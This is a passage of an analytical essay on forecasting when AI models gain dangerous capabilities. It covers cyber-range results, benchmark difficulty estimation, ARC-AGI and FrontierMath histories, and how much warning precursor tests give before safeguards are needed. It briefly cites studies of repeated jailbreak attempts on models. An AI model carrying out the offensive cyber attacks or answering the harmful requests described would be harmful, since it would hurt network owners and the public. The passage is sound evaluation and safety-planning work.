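A time limit could have made the change look sharper. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per solution and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. If GPT-5.6 Sol was slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same factor, it would have needed nearly five days, and a test with a shorter limit would record only failures. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

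There is also some evidence for a missing skill. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its ranges before. Finding a route through a network where none was planted may require this kind of research, and a model that can't do it might fail however good it is at everything else. But a model could also start doing such research because of gradual improvement at many smaller things. Step-by-step results for all three models would be the best way to choose between these explanations.

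#### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

The Astra models solved Zero Energy in the range's first round of testing, so there were no earlier partial results on the range itself to give warning. AISI had spent five months building it, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

Results on easier tests correctly indicated the direction of progress. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on The Last Ones, the easier range, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but it failed on Zero Energy, the harder one. Leading on the easier range therefore didn't mean that a model could manage the harder one, but it did show that the easier range would soon stop being informative. AISI's tests of single skills had already stopped being informative by May, when the best models were solving nearly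 all of the longest tasks and further gains could hardly change their scores.

Irregular's graded tests were better able to show progress, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already solving some tasks at three of the four difficulty levels. But Irregular predicts each task's difficulty in advance, and its predictions didn't reliably match what models found hard. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the "hard" tasks than on the "easy" ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes revising the estimates afterwards using partial progress as well as complete solutions, which is a sensible remedy. Neither model solved any "elite" task, so a forecaster would need partial scores to know whether GPT-6 Astra had come any closer to solving one.

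### What a test has to record

Failed runs contain much more information than their final scores. If a model gets 90% of steps right on a 30-step task, there is about a 65% chance that it will fail all of its first ten runs. But in those ten runs it will attempt roughly 96 steps, enough to estimate its error rate at 10%, give or take about 3 points. A forecaster can then work out that halving the error rate would raise success to 21%, halving it again to about 47%, and halving it a third time to about 69%. If the runs instead keep stopping at one step, the forecaster knows that success on the whole task could change as soon as a model can do that step. But the error rate on the other steps doesn't show when that will happen.

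This requires evaluators to record where each run stopped, how much time and how many tokens each step took, and whether the model noticed and repaired its mistakes. They also need to run the same test on older models under the same conditions, so that there is a trend to extend. A network without a planted route has no fixed list of steps, but evaluators can still define milestones that any successful attack must reach. Zhuang and colleagues' benchmark for engineering assignments similarly scores progress on a checklist as well as completion.

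Running the test from several starting points is just as important. AISI plans to do this in the next version of Zero Energy, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it. That should let evaluators measure the ability to get in separately from the ability to move around afterwards. Evaluators should also vary the time and token limits, because a model that fails at the usual limit but succeeds at ten times that limit may be only one or two releases away from not needing the extra.

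## Problems no model has solved, and arguments about what lies beyond them

Partial scores help only when models make some progress on a problem. Every model may score zero on the hardest items in a benchmark, and a wall that no model has reached yet would be among those items. Item response theory is least useful for them. Forecasters can instead look at how models solved earlier sets of unsolved problems, or use general arguments about how technologies advance.

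### Why an unsolved item has no difficulty estimate

An IRT fit looks for the difficulty that makes the observed results most likely. If M models attempt an item and all of them fail, the likelihood is the product of their chances of failing:

Likelihood = (1 − P1) × (1 − P2) × … × (1 − PM)

Raising the difficulty lowers every P and so increases the product. A higher difficulty always fits slightly better, so the best estimate is infinite.

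Software often reports a finite number anyway, because many fits include a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing any results about which difficulties are plausible. The prior is usually a bell curve centred on zero. Regularisation, a penalty on extreme values, has much the same effect. As an invented example, suppose 30 models of ability 0 each attempt two items once, and both items have a discrimination of 1. One model solves the first item and none solves the second. The table gives each item's estimated difficulty under four priors.

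| Standard deviation of the prior | Item that one model solved | Item that no model solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6.2 |

As the prior gets looser, the estimate for the solved item settles at about 3.4, while the one for the unsolved item keeps growing. The distance between the two items is 0.3 units in the top row and nearly 3 in the bottom row, although both rows use the same results.

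All unsolved items also get the same estimate. An item that the next model will solve and one that will take another ten years both land at the top of the scale, above a gap whose width depends on the analyst's prior. On a chart, this cluster looks just like a wall. Analysts usually drop unsolved items, which at least avoids the false cluster.

Whole benchmarks have a milder version of the problem, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, even though it penalises extreme values. The error could be large. As a rough example, a best model that scores 2% on a new benchmark has log-odds of −3.9. If the benchmark has WeirdML's slope of 0.08 per ECI point, its difficulty is 49 points above the model, or three and a half years of progress at 14 points a year. If it has ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the gap is 19 points, or about 16 months. We can't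 tell which slope is right from scores near zero, because every curve is almost flat there.

### What repeated attempts can reveal

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a model that solves it once in a million will both almost certainly fail on a single try. Their log-odds of success are −6.9 and −13.8, so on a problem with a discrimination of 1 they are almost seven units of ability apart. With enough attempts, evaluators can measure the difficulty of a problem that no model solves on a single try.

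It can take a lot of attempts. If a model's true success rate is 1 in 1,000, evaluators need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. A run of failures doesn't rule out much either. By the usual 95% standard, n failures in a row exclude only success rates above

Highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The figure is 31% for eight attempts, METR's usual number, and 0.3% for 1,000. The method also needs answers that are hard to guess, because 20 random guesses at a four-option question will almost certainly include the right answer.

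Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied how success grows with the number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Each extra attempt multiplies the chance of still having failed by 1 − p, so failure on a single problem falls exponentially. Earlier researchers had found that results on whole benchmarks improve much more slowly, along a power law:

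−log(average success) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When most problems are solved, the left side is close to the share still unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues found both patterns in the same data, which covered 128 mathematics problems that Pythia models had attempted many times and 159 harmful requests that people had repeatedly tried to get models such as Claude and GPT-4 to answer.

The reason is that problems differ in difficulty, and many have a success rate close to zero. This *heavy tail* of very hard problems remains after the model has solved the easier ones. In each invented benchmark in the table, 77% of problems are unsolved after one attempt.

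| Attempts per problem | Every problem equally hard | Heavy tail (b = 0.3) | A fifth out of reach, the rest equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% | 23% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | 22% | 20% |
| 1,000 | below 0.001% | 11% | 20% |

With the heavy tail, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share, indefinitely. If the model can never solve a fifth of the problems, the share levels off at 20%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a benchmark follows a power law only if the number of problems with very low success rates does too. One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, had no heavy tail because attackers eventually succeeded on every request, so it didn't follow the power law.

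A power law is therefore some evidence that difficulty ranges continuously from hard to nearly impossible, as the small-threshold explanation predicts. A plateau would suggest a distinct group of problems that the model can't solve at all. But faulty problems also produce a plateau, and so do problems with a success rate of one in a million if evaluators stop at 1,000 attempts. Success rates also don't show how long developers will take to build a model that succeeds reliably.

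Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest a way to handle problems with no successes. If 1,000 attempts at a problem all fail, its success rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. Researchers can count the problems in that position and fit a smooth distribution to all the success rates that matches the count. On simulated data, this estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual method. The method works well if the tail is smooth, but if there is a wall among the unsolved problems, the fitted distribution won't show it.

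### ARC-AGI, where a new method came first

ARC-AGI now has three versions. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first in 2019. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

Language models made almost no progress on the ARC-AGI puzzles for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. It used a new method, test-time reasoning, which is the basis of reasoning models. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the newest models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026.

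This looks a lot like a wall. Larger models hardly helped for four years, and then a new method made dozens of puzzles solvable within months. But the rise took at least two steps, because o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, scored well above GPT-4o and well below o3. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training.

The obstacle also blocked only one approach. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations reached about 20% in 2020. Test-time training, which briefly retrains a model for each task, reached 53.5% in 2024. By the end of that year, a large combination of competition entries scored 81%. Progress in the competitions was fairly steady, even though language models alone seemed to have hit a wall.

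The o3 results also show a long tail of hard puzzles. Going from 6 samples per puzzle to 1,024 roughly halved the unsolved share, from 24.3% to 12.5% on the hidden puzzles and from 17.2% to 8.5% on the public ones. The share fell much more slowly than in the heavy-tail example above. The comparison is loose, because o3 presumably had to combine its samples into an answer, so a puzzle could count as unsolved even if some samples were correct.

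#### The second and third versions

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained people solved each one. The winning competition entry scored 24% in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in December 2026, and the best reached 91.25%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, another agent revises their answers, and various compression techniques fit a large model onto modest hardware. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than a single new method. However, the entry starts from an existing language model, so we can learn little from it about how many advances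 went into building that model.

Training data may have helped too. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers trained their models, deliberately or not, on very large numbers of similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions or a stated goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what a player learned in earlier ones. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. The best models at first scored below 1%.

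| Reported | Model | Standard setup | Setup that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

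The GPT-5.5 score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the Opus 5 score is from The Decoder. The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores are from Faisal.

Part of the obstacle was the test's standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this setup deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra show a similar effect. The models improved too, since scores also rose from release to release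 on the standard setup.

These results are a good example of how low scores exaggerate difficulty. GPT-5.5's 0.43% corresponds to log-odds of −5.4. With the slope of the original ARC-AGI, that would put ARC-AGI-3 about 26 ECI points above the model, or almost two years of progress. GPT-6 Astra passed 50% on the same setup by September. (The score measures efficiency rather than the share of games solved, so this is only a rough check.)

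### FrontierMath, down to the last unsolved problem

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, and its hardest level, Tier 4, has 48 research-level problems. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that in July 2025 the best model, o4-mini, solved 6.3% of Tier 4 (three problems) and most leading models solved none.

Later that year GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Four were the same in both runs, so it solved eight in total, and a single run would have missed a quarter of them. Before Epoch AI tested this and other high-compute systems, 40 of the 48 problems had never been solved by any model.

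In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on a corrected version of Tier 4. Later that month, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that the same model had solved the last problem no model had solved before. The headline calls this the fall of AI mathematics' last high wall. The early gains, from three problems to six or eight, look more like single thresholds. Models solved about 40 more within a year, but these scores can't show how many of those solutions came with GPT-6 Astra alone.

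It is also hard to say which change in method caused the later rise. Reasoning models existed before Tier 4, so they can't explain it by themselves. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which all changed together.

Some problems looked harder than they were. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that faults were found in two of them in January 2026. One had an error in its marking program, and GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had already solved it. The other had an error in its problem statement. Two faulty problems out of 48 are enough to keep any model's score below 96%, however capable the model is.

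Leaked answers probably don't explain the early successes. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. GPT-5 Pro solved three of those 28 and five of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld, so it did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

#### Problems that people haven't solved either

Epoch AI has since moved on to problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. When it released a pilot set, described in its *FrontierMath*, no person or AI system had solved any of the problems, as far as Epoch AI knew. The full set launched in July 2026. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) adds 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August.

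These problems have no human working time to use in place of an IRT estimate. Nobody knows whether a given problem has a short solution that everyone has overlooked or needs a new theory. Many people have tried and failed to solve some of them for decades, which is evidence that they are hard, but others may have had little attention.

Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). By the formula above, four failures exclude only success rates over 53%. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would fail all four runs about two-thirds of the time, though many more runs would probably reveal that it can solve the problem. Some long-standing problems outside the benchmark have already been solved with AI help.

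### The Remote Labor Index, measured in log-odds

Paid professionals have completed every project in the Remote Labor Index, so none is impossible. The latest step, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, added about 60 completed projects, far more than any earlier step, and could look like a wall giving way.

Log-odds suggest a steadier process.

| | Score | Log-odds | Gain per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
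| October 2025 | 2.5% | −3.7 | – |
| June 2026 | 16.1% | −1.7 | 0.25 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | −0.4 | 0.26 |

When a test's score curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, steady improvement adds few projects at first and many more once models reach the middle. The last increase is about as large as steady improvement would produce on such a curve. But three scores can't rule out a wall, and the logistic curve is an assumption here, as elsewhere. The totals also don't show whether the 60 extra projects shared one obstacle.

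No change in method clearly preceded the gains, which arrived over a series of releases. Developers already had reasoning models and agents that use tools when the benchmark came out. Of the three cases, the index is the least like a wall and ARC-AGI-1 is the most. FrontierMath is harder to classify without the date on which each problem was solved.

### Whether crowded fields advance smoothly

ARC-AGI and FrontierMath are well known partly because models went on to solve them, so they may be a biased guide to the problems that remain. In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, debated what to expect beyond the available data.

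Christiano argues from two generalisations. The first is that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and the more valuable it would be, the more people work on it. If thousands of people are looking for improvements, they have probably found the easy ones already, and one small idea rarely has a huge effect. The second is that new technologies tend to start out weak. The Wright brothers' aeroplane needed many improvements before it was useful, and by the time aeroplanes mattered economically, there was an industry making them. On this view AI should advance smoothly, which is also an assumption in Google DeepMind's safety planning.

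Yudkowsky agreed that progress often takes a lot of work, but thought the conclusion needed more premises. Several companies would have to invest heavily before the decisive advance, and their investments would have to pay off along the way. That is true only if there are no large thresholds, which is the point in dispute. He also argued that core research often doesn't benefit from more than about 50 people, and that a new technology doesn't always have slightly worse predecessors that could do the same things.

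He and others compared AI with the atomic bomb, whose power depended on the physics of chain reactions. The history of ordinary explosives would have been a poor guide to it. Rohin Shah, another participant, replied that such jumps are rare, so forecasters should start from a low probability, perhaps 5%, and raise it only if they have a specific reason, such as entirely new physics. He didn't see an equivalent in AI, which seemed to him to be developing by scaling up existing methods.

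The three cases fit Christiano's view reasonably well. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen the most evenly, and it measures work that customers pay for, which gives developers the most commercial reason to improve. ARC-AGI-1 was a niche interest when language models were stuck on it. Its first competition, in 2020, had a prize pool of only $20,000. Test-time reasoning also had a weaker predecessor. Researchers found in 2022 that prompting models to write out their steps improved their answers.

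However, big steps still happened in a crowded field. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in about half a year, while several of the world's richest companies were competing. Christiano could answer that progress was fast but still passed through 8% and 30%. That is fair, but a safety team would have had only a few months to react to those scores.

Yudkowsky's best example among the three is ARC-AGI-1, where a new idea brought large gains after years of scaling had achieved little. But ARC Prize expected o3, which used that idea, to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and rival developers soon had reasoning models of their own. None of this tests his main concern, a capability with no useful weaker version. Benchmarks are unlikely to contain one, because their writers aim just beyond current models.

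### How often past technologies jumped

The research project AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate of progress. For example, a chess program in 2007 was a little more than five years ahead of the trend.

Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. This count can't be turned into a probability, because the search was incomplete and the number of technologies examined isn't given. AI Impacts nevertheless considers the base rate extremely low, and it found none of the arguments for a large jump near human-level AI convincing.

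The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend chosen for comparison, as o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 shows.

| Earlier trend | Earlier pace | Size of o3's jump |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 0% to 5% in four years | 1.25 points a year | About 57 years |
| Competition winners, 20% to 53.5% in about four and a half years | 7.4 points a year | About 3 years |
| All benchmarks in the ECI | 6 points a year | About 9 months |

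The last row uses the 4.7-point step that Epoch AI estimated when reasoning models arrived, so it covers o1 and its successors in general. The jump in the first row would be one of the largest on record if it counted, but AI Impacts looks for jumps in measures that people naturally care about, and one type of model's score on one puzzle set is a weak candidate for such a measure. The jump was small on the broadest measure.

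AI Impacts also leaves out jumps from zero, because every new technology has one. The first scooter took the number of scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress by this measure. The exclusion makes sense for scooters, but it limits what the survey can show about unsolved problems, since they all start at zero. AI Impacts replies that an important new capability would usually show up in some broader measure that was already rising. That seems right for economic output, but it is less reassuring for a specific dangerous task, where the first success may matter a great deal even if broader measures barely move.

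AI Impacts considers an argument that applies directly to freelance work. To replace a person, a system must be good enough at every part of a job, so by the time its weakest skill is adequate, it may be far better than people at the rest. The change from failing to succeeding could then be abrupt. AI Impacts answers that new technology usually takes over a job bit by bit, with people filling in for its weaknesses. People can't fill in on the Remote Labor Index, where the AI has to deliver the whole project, yet the score has still risen steadily. Projects probably differ in which skills they need, so a model's weakest skill makes it fail only some of them at any time.

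### How few innovations smooth progress needs

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has asked why progress in many areas of machine learning has been fairly consistent. The field seems to have had relatively few important advances, and each should have caused a visible jump. He suggests several explanations. Developers may improve many parts of a system at once, such as chips, code and training settings. There may be more small discoveries than people notice, or progress may follow researchers' knowledge, which grows steadily.

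The formula for random obstacles gives a rough idea of how few innovations would be enough. Suppose innovations arrive at random, each adds the same amount of progress, and the rest of the year's progress comes steadily from growing computing power. Then

Relative spread of yearly progress = share due to innovations / √(innovations per year)

| Innovations per year | All progress from innovations | 40% from innovations |
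|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 25 | 20% | 8% |

Four innovations a year, combined with steady growth in computing power, produce as smooth a trend as 25 a year would without that growth. Real progress should be smoother still, because developers refine a new method over several releases, as OpenAI did between o1 and o3. A smooth trend could therefore come from a few important ideas a year rather than many small ones.

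Frieder's competition entry supports the many-parts explanation, since its score came from improvements to prompts, memory, compression and training. ARC-AGI-1 is the exception, because computing power contributed little there for four years. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from one or two innovations, and the formula gives a very uneven curve. Progress may be just as uneven on any single capability that doesn't improve with model size, even while the average over many capabilities rises smoothly.

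## How much warning each explanation gives

Developers want a sign that a model will soon be able to carry out a dangerous task. They can look for one with a precursor task, an easier task that models should learn to do first. *Warning time* is the time between someone recognising the sign and the dangerous capability arriving. If models cross many small thresholds at a steady rate,

Warning time = (difficulty of dangerous task − difficulty of precursor) / rate of progress − delay before anyone notices

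Developers also need time to act, so

Time to spare = warning time − response time

A negative result means that the capability arrives before the developer is ready for it.

### Small thresholds at a steady pace

On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. If a dangerous task is 0.3 units harder than its precursor, or roughly seven points on the ECI, models need about six and a half months (0.3 / 0.55 years) to get from one to the other. Suppose also that the developer tests every three months and needs two months to put safeguards in place. METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to run an evaluation, so the table allows two weeks for the test.

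| Months left | At 0.55 units a year | At twice that pace |
|---|---|---|
| When a model first solves the precursor | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| After waiting three months for the next test | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| After two weeks of testing (warning time) | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| After two months of preparation (time to spare) | 1.0 | −2.2 |

Doubling the pace of progress halves only the first row of the table. The delays stay the same, so a month to spare becomes a shortfall of more than two months. The table shows the worst case, in which a model solves the precursor just after a round of testing. Monthly tests would save up to two months, almost enough to make up the shortfall.

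The rate of progress is fairly well known. Its confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year puts the first figure between 5.4 and 8.0 months. The distance is much harder to estimate, because item response theory can't place a task that no model has solved. The calculation also assumes that the units ahead will take as long to cross as the units behind. Whether they do depends on the link function.

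### Warning time in doublings

The time horizon is another way to measure the distance, because people can estimate how long a task would take a person even if no model has solved it. A precursor that takes people a quarter as long as the dangerous task is two doublings away. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal gives for METR's latest results, models need about seven months to go from one to the other. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, they would have needed 14 months.

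The lead could be badly wrong if the developer has timed people on the precursor but only guessed the length of the dangerous task. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings. An error of that size in the guess would turn the seven-month lead into three months or nearly a year.

A flat stretch of the difficulty curve reduces the warning even if the human completion times are all correct. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. In the invented figures used earlier, each doubling of task length in that range adds about a tenth of the usual difficulty. Models would then make the two doublings from 7.5 to 30 minutes in about three weeks instead of seven months.

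Today's dangerous tasks take people much longer than half an hour, but there could be another flat stretch higher up. Cotra gives a reason to expect one. Teams routinely break a month-long software project into smaller jobs, though they can't usefully divide a one-hour debugging job. If AI agents can also divide up long projects, a year-long project may be only slightly harder for them than the 80-hour tasks they can already do reliably by then. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. But it could work for many projects, and AI's success at two-week tasks would then give little warning that it could soon do much longer ones.

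Developers can partly check in advance whether a precursor task will give useful warning. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a large jump in horizon means little if the stronger and weaker models have similar success rates at both task lengths. A developer could therefore test several generations of models on tasks as long as the precursor and on tasks two or three times as long. If each model does about equally well on both, the precursor is not much easier and will give almost no warning.

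#### The first dangerous task comes early

The seven-month figure applies to a typical task of a given length, and models will be able to do some tasks sooner. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has about a 30% chance of completing a four-hour task. Much of that 30% comes from tasks the model can do nearly every time. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed on another third.

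If ten dangerous tasks each take people about four hours, a model will probably be able to do around three of them by the time its horizon reaches one hour. The precursor therefore gives warning of only the other seven. A developer that wants warning of the first dangerous task, rather than the typical one, needs a much easier precursor.

How early the warning comes also depends on what counts as solving the precursor. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. A developer that waits for reliable success will get its warning later than one that counts any success, but the earlier warning is more likely to be a fluke.

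### Below a wall, precursors raise false alarms

If there is a wall between the precursor and the dangerous task, dividing distance by rate gives the wrong answer. Models may solve every precursor below the wall and then get no closer to the dangerous task for years. A developer using the formula would expect the capability within months and, when it didn't arrive, would probably make the same forecast again.

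Suppose, as a simple model, that the wall has a 20% chance of falling each year. A developer that warns every January that the capability will arrive that year will raise four false alarms, on average, before it is right. Staff and regulators may well stop listening by then, although the chance in the fifth year is still 20%.

If the developer knows the yearly chance is 20%, it learns nothing from a quiet period. After five years without a crossing, the expected wait is still five years. In practice the developer doesn't know the chance, so a quiet period helps it make an estimate. The last column of the table covers the case where the yearly chance is either 10% or 50%, and both seemed equally likely at the start.

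| Quiet years so far | Chance next year, if known to be 20% | Chance next year, if either 10% or 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 20% | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | 12% |

Three quiet years in a row have a 73% probability if the yearly chance is 10%, but only 12.5% if it is 50%. Three such years therefore make the lower figure about six times as likely as the higher one, and the estimate for next year falls towards 10%. The estimate never falls below 10% and doesn't predict a date. If we assume nothing about which yearly chances are plausible, five quiet years exclude only those above 45%, by the formula used earlier for failed attempts.

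The chance of a wall falling in a given year may not be constant. If it will fall once developers have enough computing power, its fall becomes more likely each year, and a long quiet period is falsely reassuring.

A developer can still plan using a probability instead of a date. If the wall has a 20% chance of falling each year and safeguards take six months to prepare, there is about an 11% chance that it will fall before safeguards begun today are ready. If that risk is too high, the developer should start now, even if its test results haven't changed.

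#### Many capabilities at once

Once models get past the wall, many tasks become possible together, which can delay safeguards. Suppose ten dangerous tasks each need their own safeguard, and one team takes two months to build each one. If the tasks become possible two months apart, the team can finish each safeguard two months after the capability arrives. If all ten become possible at once, the team finishes the last safeguard after 20 months, and the average wait is 11 months. More time between the first sign and the first capability wouldn't help much unless the team used it to prepare for all ten.

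The best early warning for a wall may be success at a harmless task that the same wall blocks. If the obstacle is, say, keeping track of a plan over several days, the first model to complete a long, harmless project has probably gained the skill that the dangerous tasks also need. By then the model may be close to managing the dangerous tasks too, so developers would have to run such tests often and have the safeguards largely ready. They would also have to guess correctly which tasks share the obstacle.

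### A chain of small thresholds

How much warning evaluators get of a long attack depends on whether they score each step or only whether the whole attack succeeds. Suppose models' error rate per step halves every four months on the 30-step chain used earlier, where one mistake ruins the attempt.

| Month | Errors per step | Success on the whole task | Chance that ten full runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
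| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 4 | 10% | 4% | 65% |
| 8 | 5% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 2.5% | 47% | 0.2% |

An evaluator who records only complete successes will most likely see the first one between months 4 and 8. By about month 12.5 the model has an even chance of finishing the task, so the evaluator gets roughly five to eight months of warning. An evaluator who scores each step can start in month 0, because failed runs also show the error rate. Repeating the test would show how fast that rate is falling, and the evaluator could then forecast the rest of the table while success on the whole task was still rare.

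The earlier forecast is also less certain because it assumes that errors keep halving at the same rate and that the later steps, which few runs reach, are no harder than the early ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These calculations all depend on the pace of progress, which may have risen sharply at one leading developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 after an eleven-week investigation, warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

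Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's findings. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

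The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure is only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

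The table applies different speeds to the examples above. The wall column assumes that a new idea will overcome the wall, and that a developer working twice as fast has as many chances to find that idea in one year as it used to have in two.

| Pace compared with before | Time to cross 0.3 units | Yearly chance of crossing the wall | Time for the chain to go from 20% errors to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
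| 1 | 6.5 months | 20% | 12.5 months |
| 1.4 | 4.7 months | 27% | 8.9 months |
| 2 | 3.3 months | 36% | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 2.2 months | 49% | 4.2 months |

A factor of 1.4 seems better for someone watching the whole industry, and a factor of 2 for Anthropic's own planning. The wall column needs more care because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A wall that will fall only when developers have a certain amount of computing power may therefore be no closer than before, except to the extent that better algorithms reduce the amount they need.

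Halving the 3.6-month doubling time as well would be a mistake, because it could count the same acceleration twice. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, while the 3.6 months comes from results published in November 2026, so that figure may already include part of the acceleration. The figure is also only a little shorter than the four months Moss reported before, so the time horizons don't clearly show a doubling of pace. But a recent change would take a while to show up in a trend fitted to several years of models.

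#### If the acceleration feeds on itself

METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would mean for researchers. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods, which make the same compute go further. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

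Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't grow any faster, finding methods two to three times as fast requires the work to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12. The two figures are close, but the calculation rests on several rough assumptions, and people's estimates of their own productivity are a weak check on it.

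If better models keep speeding up the research that produces the next ones, the pace itself will keep rising. For a pace that doubles every year,

Years needed = log₂(1 + 0.693 × distance / starting pace)

| Distance | Steady 0.55 units a year | Steady 1.1 units a year | 1.1 units a year, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 units | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 3.0 months |
| 1.1 units | 24 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |

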